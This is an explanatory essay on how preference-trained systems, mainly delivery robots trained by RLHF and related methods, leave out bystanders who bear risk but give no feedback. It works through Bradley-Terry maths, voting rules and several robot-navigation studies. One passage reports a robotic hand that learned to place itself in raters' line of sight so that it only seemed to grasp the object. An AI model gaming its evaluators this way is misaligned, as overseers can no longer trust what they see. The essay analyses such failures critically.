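# Third parties who bear risk but give no feedback in preference-trained systems

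## Who is asked and who bears the risk

A preference-trained system learns how to behave from people's judgements of its behaviour. Those judgements usually come from the people who run the system, the people it serves, or workers paid to rate it. A third party is someone the system affects who neither runs nor uses it, and who gave no feedback in its training.

A wheeled robot carrying someone's lunch along a city pavement involves four parties. The operator is the company that deploys the robot and sets its task. The user is the customer waiting for the lunch. The raters are the people whose comparisons, scores or corrections become training data. The people walking past are bystanders, third parties who are physically present where the system acts. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) calls them "incidentally copresent persons", meaning people with no prior intention of engaging with the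 robot.

The operator of a delivery robot risks losing the robot and the customer risks losing a meal, and both can easily complain. A bystander risks physical injury. In the autumn of 2023, Trudy Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at a university garage in Tempe, Arizona. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that her lawsuit against Starship Technologies alleges that one of its delivery robots crossed in front of her, reversed as she walked behind it, and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. According to the campus police report, the robot drove away and then reversed a second time. The lawsuit's claims are still unproven, but nobody disputes that Perez hadn't ordered a delivery.

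Most encounters do far less harm. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of robots on crowded streets, found that pedestrians consistently gave way to them. Restaurant workers who load the robots said in the same study that they felt more comfortable with them than with human couriers, so people who do business with the operator may experience the robots quite differently. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes passers-by in Tallinn freeing robots stuck in the snow, and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes the worry that this help was free labour for a delivery company. Economists would call both stepping aside for a robot and freeing one externalities, meaning costs or benefits of a choice that fall on someone who took no part in it.

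### Risk and harm

Harm is what actually happens to a person, such as a fall or a fracture, and risk is the chance of harm beforehand. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes two collisions in Tallinn. In April 2020 a delivery robot struck the wheel of a turning bus and hurt nobody. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Both robots exposed other people to a chance of harm, which philosophers call risk imposition. The two acts may have been about equally bad ex ante, judged by people's prospects beforehand, but the second was much worse ex post, judged by the harms that resulted.

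The 2026 collision shows that a delivery robot can endanger people beyond the pavement. The passengers who fell were inside a bus and had no dealings with the robot. Their injuries are weak evidence about preference training, though. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the robot's sensors. On that account, the robot misread a signal rather than having learned the wrong priorities.

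Companies are less likely to hear about risk than about harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes two million deliveries a year, and one delivery in a million injures a bystander. The operator should expect about two injuries a year. If each delivery passes a hundred people, the chance of injury per encounter is one in a hundred million, so someone who meets 300 robots a year has a three-in-a-million chance of being injured that year. Nobody notices a risk that small or writes to the company about it.

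Harm does lead to complaints. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction after the 2026 collision, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. An attorney whom KYMA interviewed about the Perez case expects the prospect of large losses to force companies to make their products safer. The attorney may well be right, but this pressure starts only after someone is hurt, and the many people who were exposed but unharmed have nothing to report.

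### How reward learning works

Reward learning means estimating, from human feedback, a numerical score that the system is then trained to maximise. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps, which look like this for the robot:

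1. Raters compare two behaviours. In one clip the robot squeezes past a pedestrian and arrives in four minutes; in the other it waits and arrives in five. Each rater marks the better clip.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a behaviour and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the clips that raters preferred get the higher numbers (the usual formula, Bradley-Terry, converts the gap between two scores into a probability of being preferred).
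3. Engineers train the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, to score well on the reward model. They commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the policy's starting behaviour.

People take part only in the first step of this procedure. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, a piece of feedback is $y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the behaviour shown, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a human whose desires are assumed to fit some reward function. The reward model approximates the evaluations of $\mathcal{H}$, and the policy is then trained to score well on that approximation. $\mathcal{H}$ may stand for thousands of raters, and the mathematics doesn't specify who they should be. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, hold the organisation that builds the application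 responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

People can also give feedback by correcting a system instead of comparing clips. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a pavement robot partly on such corrections. The policy first learns to imitate human driving, including 300 hours of remote-controlled travel by a fleet of 281 robots. A person then watches the robot through a remote console and takes over whenever it is about to do something unsafe or socially inappropriate. Each takeover yields a comparison in which the human's command is preferred to the robot's own plan. These comparisons train the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to favour the type of manoeuvre the human chose. This stage used about 13,000 video frames of interventions, some of them simulated.

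He et al. include avoiding collisions with pedestrians and obstacles in the robot's task, as part of safe and socially compliant travel. A supervisor who stops the robot for a toddler protects the toddler, who gave no feedback. The interests of people who are never asked can therefore still count, to the extent that a supervisor notices those people and cares about them.

Chatbots collect a cheaper signal when users press the thumbs-up button under an answer, and a company can treat each press as a score. A user who presses it may have spent the conversation complaining about a sister, who has no way to rate the answer. Casper and colleagues warn that cost pressure pushes companies towards free feedback from product users, and that the resulting data can be biased.

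### Four positions

A person whom a preference-trained system affects can stand in one of four positions towards its training.

- **Asked and counted.** The person gave feedback, and the trained system reflects it.
- **Asked but outvoted.** Ninety raters like a brisk robot, and ten who walk with sticks want one that waits. If the engineers keep only the majority's answer, the ten leave no trace in the data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the failure to heed a minority where ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse".
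- **Reachable but never asked.** Perez worked in a garage where the robots ran, and anyone could have walked over and talked to her. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* reports work that brought people with mobility disabilities together with robot practitioners. Delivery robots can block the walkways such people depend on, so they had a good deal to say.
- **Unable to answer.** Some people cannot be identified in advance. Infants and animals cannot reply to a questionnaire, and future people do not exist yet.

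This section covers people who could be asked for feedback but never are, and people who are unable to give it. Outvoted raters have a legitimate complaint, but it is about how a developer combines answers. A better voting rule might fix that problem, though no voting rule helps people who give no answers.

Whether third parties were impossible to ask or merely ignored can depend on whether they are described as individuals or as a group. Nobody training a robot in 2025 could have named the passengers who would be standing in a particular Tallinn bus the following October, but Tallinn bus riders as a group are easy to find and could have been surveyed about robots at crossings. An operator who says that the victims were unknowable may be right about the individuals, even though it could have asked similar people throughout the city. Infants, animals and people not yet born can't answer however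 they are described, so someone else has to speak for them.

Whether a person is asked for feedback or only bears the risk also depends on the system. A customer who rates a delivery by one company's robot is a bystander to other companies' robots.

### What the raters' judgements are for

Whether it is a fault to leave these people out depends on what the raters were supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles that the literature on training language models seldom separates. Raters may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority. Coyne means the analysis to cover almost any method that trains on human preference data, so it should also apply to robots. The analysis addresses unrepresentative pools of raters, and applying it to people outside the pool goes slightly beyond the text.

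On the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot precursor from 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own answers. On the extension model, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are "simply misplaced". The same must go for complaints that the pool included no pedestrians, since adding pedestrians and then selecting those who agree with the company would change nothing.

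If the raters only copy the designers' judgement, a robot that crowds people off the pavement reflects what the designers wanted or failed to think about. Although this model sounds dismissive of third parties, it leaves all of the responsibility with the developer, which Coyne counts as a merit.

The evidence model treats raters as informants. On questions of fact, such as whether a manoeuvre is dangerous, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given situation often know things about it that outsiders miss. A wheelchair user, for example, knows what happens when a robot parks across a dropped kerb. For such questions, the pool of raters needs variety more than proportional numbers, and a handful of wheelchair users might be enough. Leaving third parties out is an ordinary scientific mistake because it discards data. Other data could therefore fill the gap. Injury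 records could supply some of the missing information, and a paediatrician can say something useful about infants.

Adding more raters of the same kind will not supply the missing feedback from third parties. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching it in two dimensions. Because they could not tell whether the hand was reaching the object or only seemed to be, it learned to place itself in their line of sight. Raters can only report on what they see, and a clip of a delivery robot that ends when the lunch arrives doesn't show what happened to traffic behind the robot.

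Raters may instead supply evidence about what a community thinks, for instance about how close a robot should come to people on a pavement. In that case they should be sampled as in a poll, so that they mirror the relevant population. For a private writing assistant, that population may be just the users. For a robot on a public street, it has to include everyone who walks there, so a sample of customers is inadequate. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of the raters in OpenAI's 2022 work were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34. Such a group may judge summaries perfectly well, but it is a poor sample for learning what people in Estonia consider acceptable on a pavement.

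The authority model asks the most. Here raters act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers reason to comply because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks a lone paid rater has no such standing. A group might acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by it. A panel of customers fails the test with regard to pedestrians even if it guesses every pedestrian's wishes correctly, since accuracy was never what gave it the right to decide. (Whether pedestrians could confer that right by consenting is a separate matter.)

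Coyne's example of the authority model in practice shows how hard it is to satisfy. Jury learning, a method from 2022, models each rater individually and lets a developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. The jurors come from the training dataset, so someone who never labelled anything cannot be a juror, whatever proportions the developer sets. The problem is worse for infants and animals, because no random draw will ever produce one who can vote.

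A company can also claim to follow one model while following another. Coyne calls this misattribution. A developer advertises the independent judgement of its raters but keeps control by selecting and instructing them, so it appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept. A claim that a system follows "human preferences" is open to the same suspicion when those humans were all customers.

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into parts and choosing a model for each, which is fairly natural for the delivery robot. Its tone of voice can be left largely to the designers, who have something like a property right in the style of their product. Safe stopping distance is a question of fact and calls for evidence. Reasonable people seem to keep disagreeing about who should give way on a narrow pavement, with no independent standard to settle it, and Coyne allows either extension or authority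 for such questions. The case for extension is weaker here than for a chatbot's style, because it rests partly on the company's rights over its own product, and those rights don't extend to the pavement.

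## How people who are not asked drop out of a learned reward

The standard formula for turning comparisons into a reward accounts only for what raters value. A pedestrian's injury therefore lowers the learned reward only if raters notice it and care enough about it.

### What the fitting recovers

Let $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ be the value that a rater puts on two behaviours. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the rater prefers A with probability

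$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two behaviours are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one unit in A's favour raises A's chance to 73%, and a gap of two units raises it to 88%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies the formula with the binary logit, which economists have long used to model choices.

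Now let $p$ be the share of comparisons that A wins, and let $d$ be the gap between the two scores in the reward model. Engineers choose the $d$ that minimises the loss

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the minimum falls where $\sigma(d) = p$. If raters choose as the model assumes, $p$ equals $\sigma(u(A) - u(B))$, and therefore $d = u(A) - u(B)$. With enough comparisons, the fit recovers the raters' utility difference exactly. (It recovers differences only, since adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Rawat adds that even the differences hold only for the kinds of behaviour that the comparisons cover.)

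A learned reward that ignores pedestrians may therefore come from statistics that worked perfectly. The recovered utility belongs to the raters, and other people enter it only through the raters' concern for them. In the simplest version, a rater's utility is

$$u = (\text{operator's gain}) + c \times (\text{passer-by's gain}),$$

with losses as negative gains. The coefficient $c$ measures how much the rater cares. At $c = 0$ the passer-by doesn't matter at all, and at $c = 1$ the passer-by matters as much as the operator.

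### A robot that passes too close

Suppose a delivery robot can squeeze past a pedestrian or wait. If it squeezes past, the operator gains 2 units and the pedestrian loses 3, perhaps from being frightened and stepping into the road, so total welfare falls by 1. (The numbers are invented and assume a common scale for both people's gains and losses.) The learned difference in favour of squeezing past is $2 - 3c$.

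| Raters' concern $c$ | Learned difference | Chance that a rater prefers the close pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

Raters with no concern for the pedestrian prefer the close pass 88% of the time, although it leaves people worse off overall. The preference reverses only when raters give the pedestrian's discomfort more than two-thirds the weight of the company's time ($c > 2/3$). Raters who give it half the weight are hardly callous, but they would still teach the robot to pass close.

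Training the policy can then turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of that step. Each behaviour's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Raters with $c = 0.6$, just short of the threshold, split 55 to 45 in favour of the close pass, which gives a learned reward difference of 0.2. If the robot starts out choosing each behaviour equally often and $\beta$ is 20, it ends up choosing the close pass 98% of the time.

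Raters must also be able to see the loss. If a clip shows only a fraction $s$ of it, the learned difference becomes $2 - 3cs$. An impartial rater ($c = 1$) watching footage from the robot's forward camera may miss the pedestrian stumbling behind it. If half the loss is out of view, that rater still prefers the close pass 62% of the time.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people changes neither $c$ nor $s$. With $c = 0$, a thousand comparisons give an estimated learned difference of 2, give or take 0.2, and a hundred thousand reduce the margin to 0.02. The estimate becomes more precise but still leaves out the pedestrian. Recruiting different raters might help, as might adding a rear-facing camera.

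### Injuries too rare for the clips

Rare harm raises a separate difficulty, which remains even if raters care a great deal. Leave the pedestrian's fright aside, and suppose that each close pass carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury costing 1,000,000 units. The expected cost is 10 units, five times what the operator gains. Yet the chance that 1,000 labelled clips of close passes include even one such injury is about 1%:

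$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.01.$$

In the other 99% of cases, raters see a thousand harmless manoeuvres and sensibly prefer the faster one.

Here more labels from the same people can help, since about 300,000 clips would give a 95% chance of catching at least one injury, but catching injuries isn't enough. Suppose the engineers collect ten million clips, about a hundred of which show an injury, and every rater who sees an injury prefers waiting. If the reward model scores the manoeuvre without regard to how it turned out, each injury counts as one vote for waiting, even though it does a million units of harm. Almost nine million votes favour squeezing past, so those hundred votes change the learned difference by less than 0.0001.

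Engineers could instead include the outcome in the reward model's input, so that a clip ending in an injury gets its own low score. The difficulty is deciding how low that score should be. Bradley-Terry estimates the size of a gap from how often raters disagree, and nobody disagrees about a serious injury. A gap of 20 units and a gap of a million units both produce unanimous labels. The loss above then has no minimum, because a wider gap always fits slightly better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles such cases by adding a penalty on large scores, so the penalty determines how low an injury scores, rather than the severity of the harm. If the score for an injury settles 20 units down, the risk of injury lowers the expected score per pass by 0.0002 units instead of 10.

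Casper and colleagues describe the same weakness with a milder example. One action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10 on 40% of examples, and evaluators overlook its value on the rest. Comparisons favour the first action, although the second is worth more on average, because they lead to policies with a high median performance rather than a high mean. A manoeuvre that almost always goes well but very occasionally maims someone also has a high median performance, because the rare injuries barely affect the median.

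More labels solve the problem of rare harm when they reflect how often the harm happens and how severe it is. One way to get such labels is to use near misses. If one close pass in 500 makes somebody stumble, 1,000 clips of close passes should show about two stumbles, and injury records can supply the rate at which stumbles cause fractures. Another way is to state the risk in the question, so that raters compare a short wait with a pass that injures one person in 100,000. The learned difference is then $2 - 10c$, which favors waiting once $c$ exceeds 0.2. This comparison is hard for raters because people are bad at weighing probabilities this small. Still, the calculation shows that modest concern can be enough to prevent grave harm, provided that raters know about the risk.

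### Outvoted raters and absent people

A pedestrian who rated the options and was outvoted is better off than one who was never asked, because of how reward learning combines the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options when a randomly chosen rater compares them.

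Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the minimum of the loss, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the options in the same order.

In a hypothetical example, 100 raters rank three manoeuvres. Fifty-five rank squeezing past first, slowing down second and stopping third. The other 45, who walk with sticks, rank slowing down first, stopping second and squeezing past third.

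| Manoeuvre | Borda count with all 100 raters | Borda count without the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Slow down | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Stop | 0.225 | 0.00 |

A majority prefers squeezing past to slowing down, but slowing down wins, because nobody ranks it last. The 45 are a minority and their ratings still change how the robot behaves. Remove them from the pool and the robot squeezes past. (Many developers reduce each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this gives the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories. Under that rule squeezing past wins with all 100 raters present, so even the compromise disappears.)

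Being in the pool of raters doesn't guarantee good treatment. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority a little and hurts the poorer students a lot. A Borda count effectively replaces each rater's utility for an option with its place in that rater's ranking, so very strong preferences count for less. The researchers see a case for this in some settings, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

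Researchers have developed methods that account for disagreement among raters, and these do help people who are outvoted. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful chatbot answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The model was not told which was which. In one version of the method, the visible features of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict between the two criteria. Judging answers by the low end of their spread also made the reward model less likely to score a harmful answer higher. It did so on 13% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, against 25% for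 an ordinary reward model.

Other proposals collect more data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is bitterly and evenly split, whereas two can under mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that identifying a hidden mixture of preferences requires rankings of three or more answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) investigates how many comparisons each user must make before the population's average utility can be recovered, and notes that one user's data may not help in learning another's preferences.

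All of these methods get more information from people who answer, but none can account for someone who doesn't. Suppose the raters have $c = 0$, and compare a world where the close pass harms the pedestrian by 3 units with one where it harms them by 3,000. The raters give the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds, so any algorithm that works only from those answers must produce the same reward in both. If every rater is happy with the close pass, a method for detecting disagreement will correctly find none.

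Reweighting, like jury learning, cannot add the views of people who are missing from the rater pool. A developer can count one wheelchair user's answers fifty times, but if the pool has no wheelchair users, there are no answers to reweight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained on pooled feedback affects people as if it answered each query by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. Outvoted raters still have a small chance of being drawn, but people outside the pool cannot be drawn at all.

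### Considerate raters

Third parties have no direct route into the reward, but they may have good indirect ones. Raters can consider more than the company's time, and most people would mark down a robot that forced somebody into the road. Developers can also give raters written instructions to look out for bystanders, or forbid dangerous manoeuvres outright. These safeguards are probably enough for many ordinary harms.

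Some theory suggests that considerate raters can help. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) models voters who put weight $1-\gamma$ on their own utility and weight $\gamma$ on the average utility of everyone voting. Without public spirit, any deterministic rule based on rankings can pick an outcome arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, if 50 voters each gain 1 from option $a$ and the other 50 each gain 100 from option $b$, the rankings are balanced and a tie-break may well choose $a$.

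If every voter gives even a little weight to other people's welfare, the worst-case ratio between the best option's welfare and the winner's becomes finite. Under the Borda voting rule, this ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of options. Under the Copeland rule, it stays below a constant. These guarantees weaken only gradually when voters misjudge other people's welfare.

The model's average over "everyone" includes only the voters, so it leaves out a pedestrian who has no vote. To count the pedestrian, raters would have to extend their public spirit to people outside the pool, and in the close-pass example they would need a lot of it. A rater who otherwise sides with the operator, and who averages over the operator and the pedestrian, opposes the close pass only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8.

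Experiments have had mixed results on whether training an AI makes people more considerate. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 participants made 30 choices about how to divide money with a partner. An algorithm learned from each person's choices and then made a further division itself. Some participants learned that their choices would also train an algorithm dividing money between two future strangers. This information alone didn't make them less selfish. Participants were fairer when they had a financial stake in the future division and a coin flip could give them the receiver's share. Each group had only 30 to 34 deciders, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

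If the result carries over to robots, raters who might meet the robot on their own street will probably be more careful than raters in another country. But the comparison is loose, because participants in the experiment gave up their own money to be fair, whereas a paid rater loses nothing by siding with a pedestrian.

WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes a more encouraging experiment. People who believed they were training an AI more often sought a fair share of a payout, even at some cost to themselves, and kept doing so after the training stopped. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Someone who seeks a fair share is partly defending her own interests, so the result is weak evidence of concern for strangers.

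Raters' judgements of harm can be unstable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and removed the raters who answered most inconsistently. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A third party who relies on those verdicts for protection could gain or lose it depending on which raters the developer keeps.

Considerate raters can protect a third party only if they see the loss and their concern exceeds the operator's gain divided by that loss. This ratio is 2/3 for the frightened pedestrian and 1/5 for the rare injury once raters know the odds. Considerate raters are therefore better able to prevent serious known dangers than the small impositions that make up most encounters with a robot.

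### Written guidelines

A guideline can raise $c$ without making raters care more about third parties. A rater who doesn't care about pedestrians can still follow an instruction to prefer the clip in which no pedestrian has to change course.

What raters are told to look for can greatly change what a reward model learns. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of the trick prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so on under 4%. But on ordinary questions, this second model scored the more helpful answer higher only about half the time, no better than chance. Raters told to avoid harm also need some guidance on how much helpfulness to give up for it.

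A workable guideline must therefore name the people who count besides the user and the operator, and describe the losses to look for, including any that happen off camera. It must also specify how to weigh those losses against others, such as delay. "Consider pedestrians" leaves $c$ to each rater's discretion, so the guideline needs a rule like "a pedestrian's step into the road outweighs any delay under a minute." Somebody then has to check that raters comply. Casper and colleagues found no public research, as of 2023, on how the choice of instructions affects the result.

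In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model replaces human raters on harmlessness by judging answers against a short list of written principles. A principle can mention infants or future people, who could never serve as raters. But as Rawat observes, the encoded preferences then trace back to whatever does the labelling. If the people who wrote the principles misjudge what a close pass is like for someone with a stick, every label will reflect the mistake. On Coyne's extension model, the designers are answerable for that mistake.

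### Hard safety rules

A hard rule forbids some behaviours whatever their reward. If the robot may never pass within a metre of a person at more than walking pace, the sign of $2 - 3c$ no longer affects whether it makes such a pass. Klockmann and colleagues favour explicit ethical rules for a similar reason: most people are not ideal models of ethical behaviour, so a machine that only aggregates their choices will copy their faults.

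To work, a rule needs a quantity the robot can measure, a threshold based on evidence about harm, and priority over the reward when the two conflict. The evidence can come from injury records or from trials with people who use wheelchairs, so the rule can protect people who never rated a clip. It protects them only against dangers its writers foresaw, and only as well as the sensors allow. A rule against crossing on red doesn't help if the robot can't tell that the light is red, which Starship says is what went wrong in Tallinn.

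The learned reward also still shapes what the robot does within the rule. If the reward favours close passes, a robot that must keep a metre away will tend to pass at just over a metre. That may be safe for most adults but alarming for someone who is unsteady on their feet. A rule can limit the harm to a pedestrian, but within that limit the pedestrian's comfort counts only as far as the raters cared about it.

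## Robots that move among pedestrians

In three recent systems for training robots to move through crowds, the preferences come from a remote operator who takes over the controls, from annotators who watch footage from the robot's camera, and from a formula that the researchers wrote. People who walk past the robot seldom have a say in its training, although a few studies ask them afterwards what they thought of it.

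### Corrections from a remote operator

FlowPilot is the navigation policy that He and colleagues tuned with operators' takeovers. With the operator's path $x^+$ preferred to the robot's own plan $x^-$, the basic loss for one takeover is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(x^+ \mid s) - \log \pi(x^- \mid s)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\pi(x \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives path $x$ in situation $s$, $\beta$ sets how much the gap between the two paths counts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the policy gives squeezing past someone a 60% chance and waiting a 20% chance, and the operator makes the robot wait. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.29.

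The situation $s$ consists of recent camera images, a GPS goal and the robot's estimated position, so a pedestrian appears in the formula only as pixels in those images. If the operator lets a close pass go ahead, there is no $x^+$ to learn from, however the pedestrian felt about it.

The loss can also miss small corrections. In practice, FlowPilot applies it to a set of 64 typical paths. If the operator's path and the robot's plan are both closest to the same typical path, their probabilities are equal and the loss provides no training signal. The policy then has to learn to give the pedestrian a little more room from another term, which pulls the robot's detailed path towards the operator's.

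Some of the corrections came from an automated planner, which took over in simulation when the robot strayed more than a metre on average from a reference route, or got close to a collision or the edge of the pavement. The preference pairs from these corrections reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the planner.

He and colleagues tested the tuned robot on 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km. The share of the distance under human control fell by 40%, from 2.0% to 1.2%, which over 2.8 km would mean about 34 metres of human driving instead of 56. Takeovers per unit of distance fell by 52.1%.

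The robot did improve, but by the operator's standards. Operators took over when the robot approached pedestrians or obstacles, or drifted towards ground it shouldn't drive on, so fewer takeovers probably meant fewer alarming moments for pedestrians too. However, an operator who tolerates close passes will not correct them in training or count them in the test. The researchers also report that the robot was socially compliant over 92.8% of the distance, up from 90.4%. It was therefore non-compliant over about 7% of the distance, while a human was driving for about 1%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that operators did not take over during much of the non-compliant driving.

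The simulated trials had more mixed results. On the standard robot, preference tuning reduced the share of trials with a collision from 43% to 31%. On a robot with different dynamics and a different camera, the share rose from 21% to 49%, even though the robot completed more of its routes. A company that tracked only completed routes would have counted this change as progress. The obstacles in these trials were not necessarily people.

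### Five questions about the robot

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) had annotators answer five yes-or-no questions about footage from a robot's own camera: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally. The footage included about 107,000 frames from robots that people had driven around a university campus in Texas. The researchers added about 33,000 frames of their own, mostly short clips that stop just before a collision or some other unsafe move.

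The annotator's answers determine a ranking of 25 possible actions, each combining one of five speeds with one of five rates of turning. The human driver's action ranks first, or a safer one does if the annotator reported danger. Other actions rank lower the more they differ from the top action, and the annotator's answers determine which directions count as acceptable alternatives. A reward model is then trained to reproduce the ranking using the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists.

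All five questions are about the robot. If somebody is standing on the left, the annotator should answer that the robot can't turn left, but the answer would be the same for a rubbish bin. Even the question about danger is about danger to the robot. An annotator might well regard frightening a child as "suboptimal", but the questionnaire leaves that to their judgment.

The drivers probably do more to protect pedestrians than the annotators do. The campus dataset was meant to demonstrate socially compliant driving, and the drivers' actions usually rank highest. If a driver gave people plenty of room, the reward model can learn to reward that behavior even if no annotator thought about pedestrians.

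Real-world tests support using the method to get robots to their destinations. Seneviratne and colleagues tested each method ten times in each of three settings. One policy trained on the learned reward reached its goal without a collision in 80%, 90% and 80% of trials. The same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward did so in 50%, 10% and 0%.

In the low-light setting, though, the policy that reached its goal 90% of the time tended to pass closer to pedestrians than a planner that used the same learned reward and succeeded 70% of the time. The researchers measured success, path length and similarity to a human driver's path, but not how pedestrians felt.

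The robot's camera also had a narrow view. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once it was out of frame. Annotators had the same view, so they were badly placed to notice a person beside or behind the robot.

### Labels from a formula

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, do without raters. They argue that human labels are expensive and subjective, and they compare pairs of short simulated runs by written rules, in strict order:

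1. **Collision.** If only one run contains a collision with a pedestrian, the other run wins by 0.9 to 0.1.
2. **Goal progress.** Otherwise, the run that gets further towards the goal wins, with a starting label of 0.7 to 0.3.
3. **Risk exposure.** The time that the robot spends in a pedestrian's danger zone adjusts the progress label slightly.

The adjustment is

$$\alpha = 0.1 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right),$$

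where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the shares of time that the two runs spend in a danger zone, and the denominator is the range of exposure across the dataset. The difference between two runs can't exceed the range, so the fraction is at most 1. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, $\alpha$ is at most about 0.076.

Suppose run A gets 1.01 metres closer to the goal and spends the whole time in somebody's danger zone, while run B gets 1.00 metres closer and never enters one. Run A still wins, by about 0.62 to 0.38, because one extra centimetre of progress outweighs the largest possible difference in exposure.

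The Bradley-Terry formula converts each label into the gap in reward that the model should learn:

| Run A compared with run B | Label for A | Reward gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Only B has a collision | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A makes more progress, equal exposure | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A makes more progress, maximum extra exposure | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Equal progress, maximum extra exposure for A | 0.42 | −0.31 |

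Exposure can decide which run wins only when both make exactly the same progress, which must be rare when a simulator measures distance continuously. (Chen and colleagues describe the quantities in the denominator as numbers of risk events rather than shares of time. On that reading, the adjustment would never exceed 0.007 in their 15-step runs.) The exposure measure is also crude, because it counts a robot at the edge of a danger zone the same as one that is almost touching somebody.

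The first rule favors the run without a collision, so it decides the comparison only when exactly one run has a collision. If both do, the run with more progress wins. A run that hits three people hard would therefore beat a run that brushes against one person if it ended nearer the goal.

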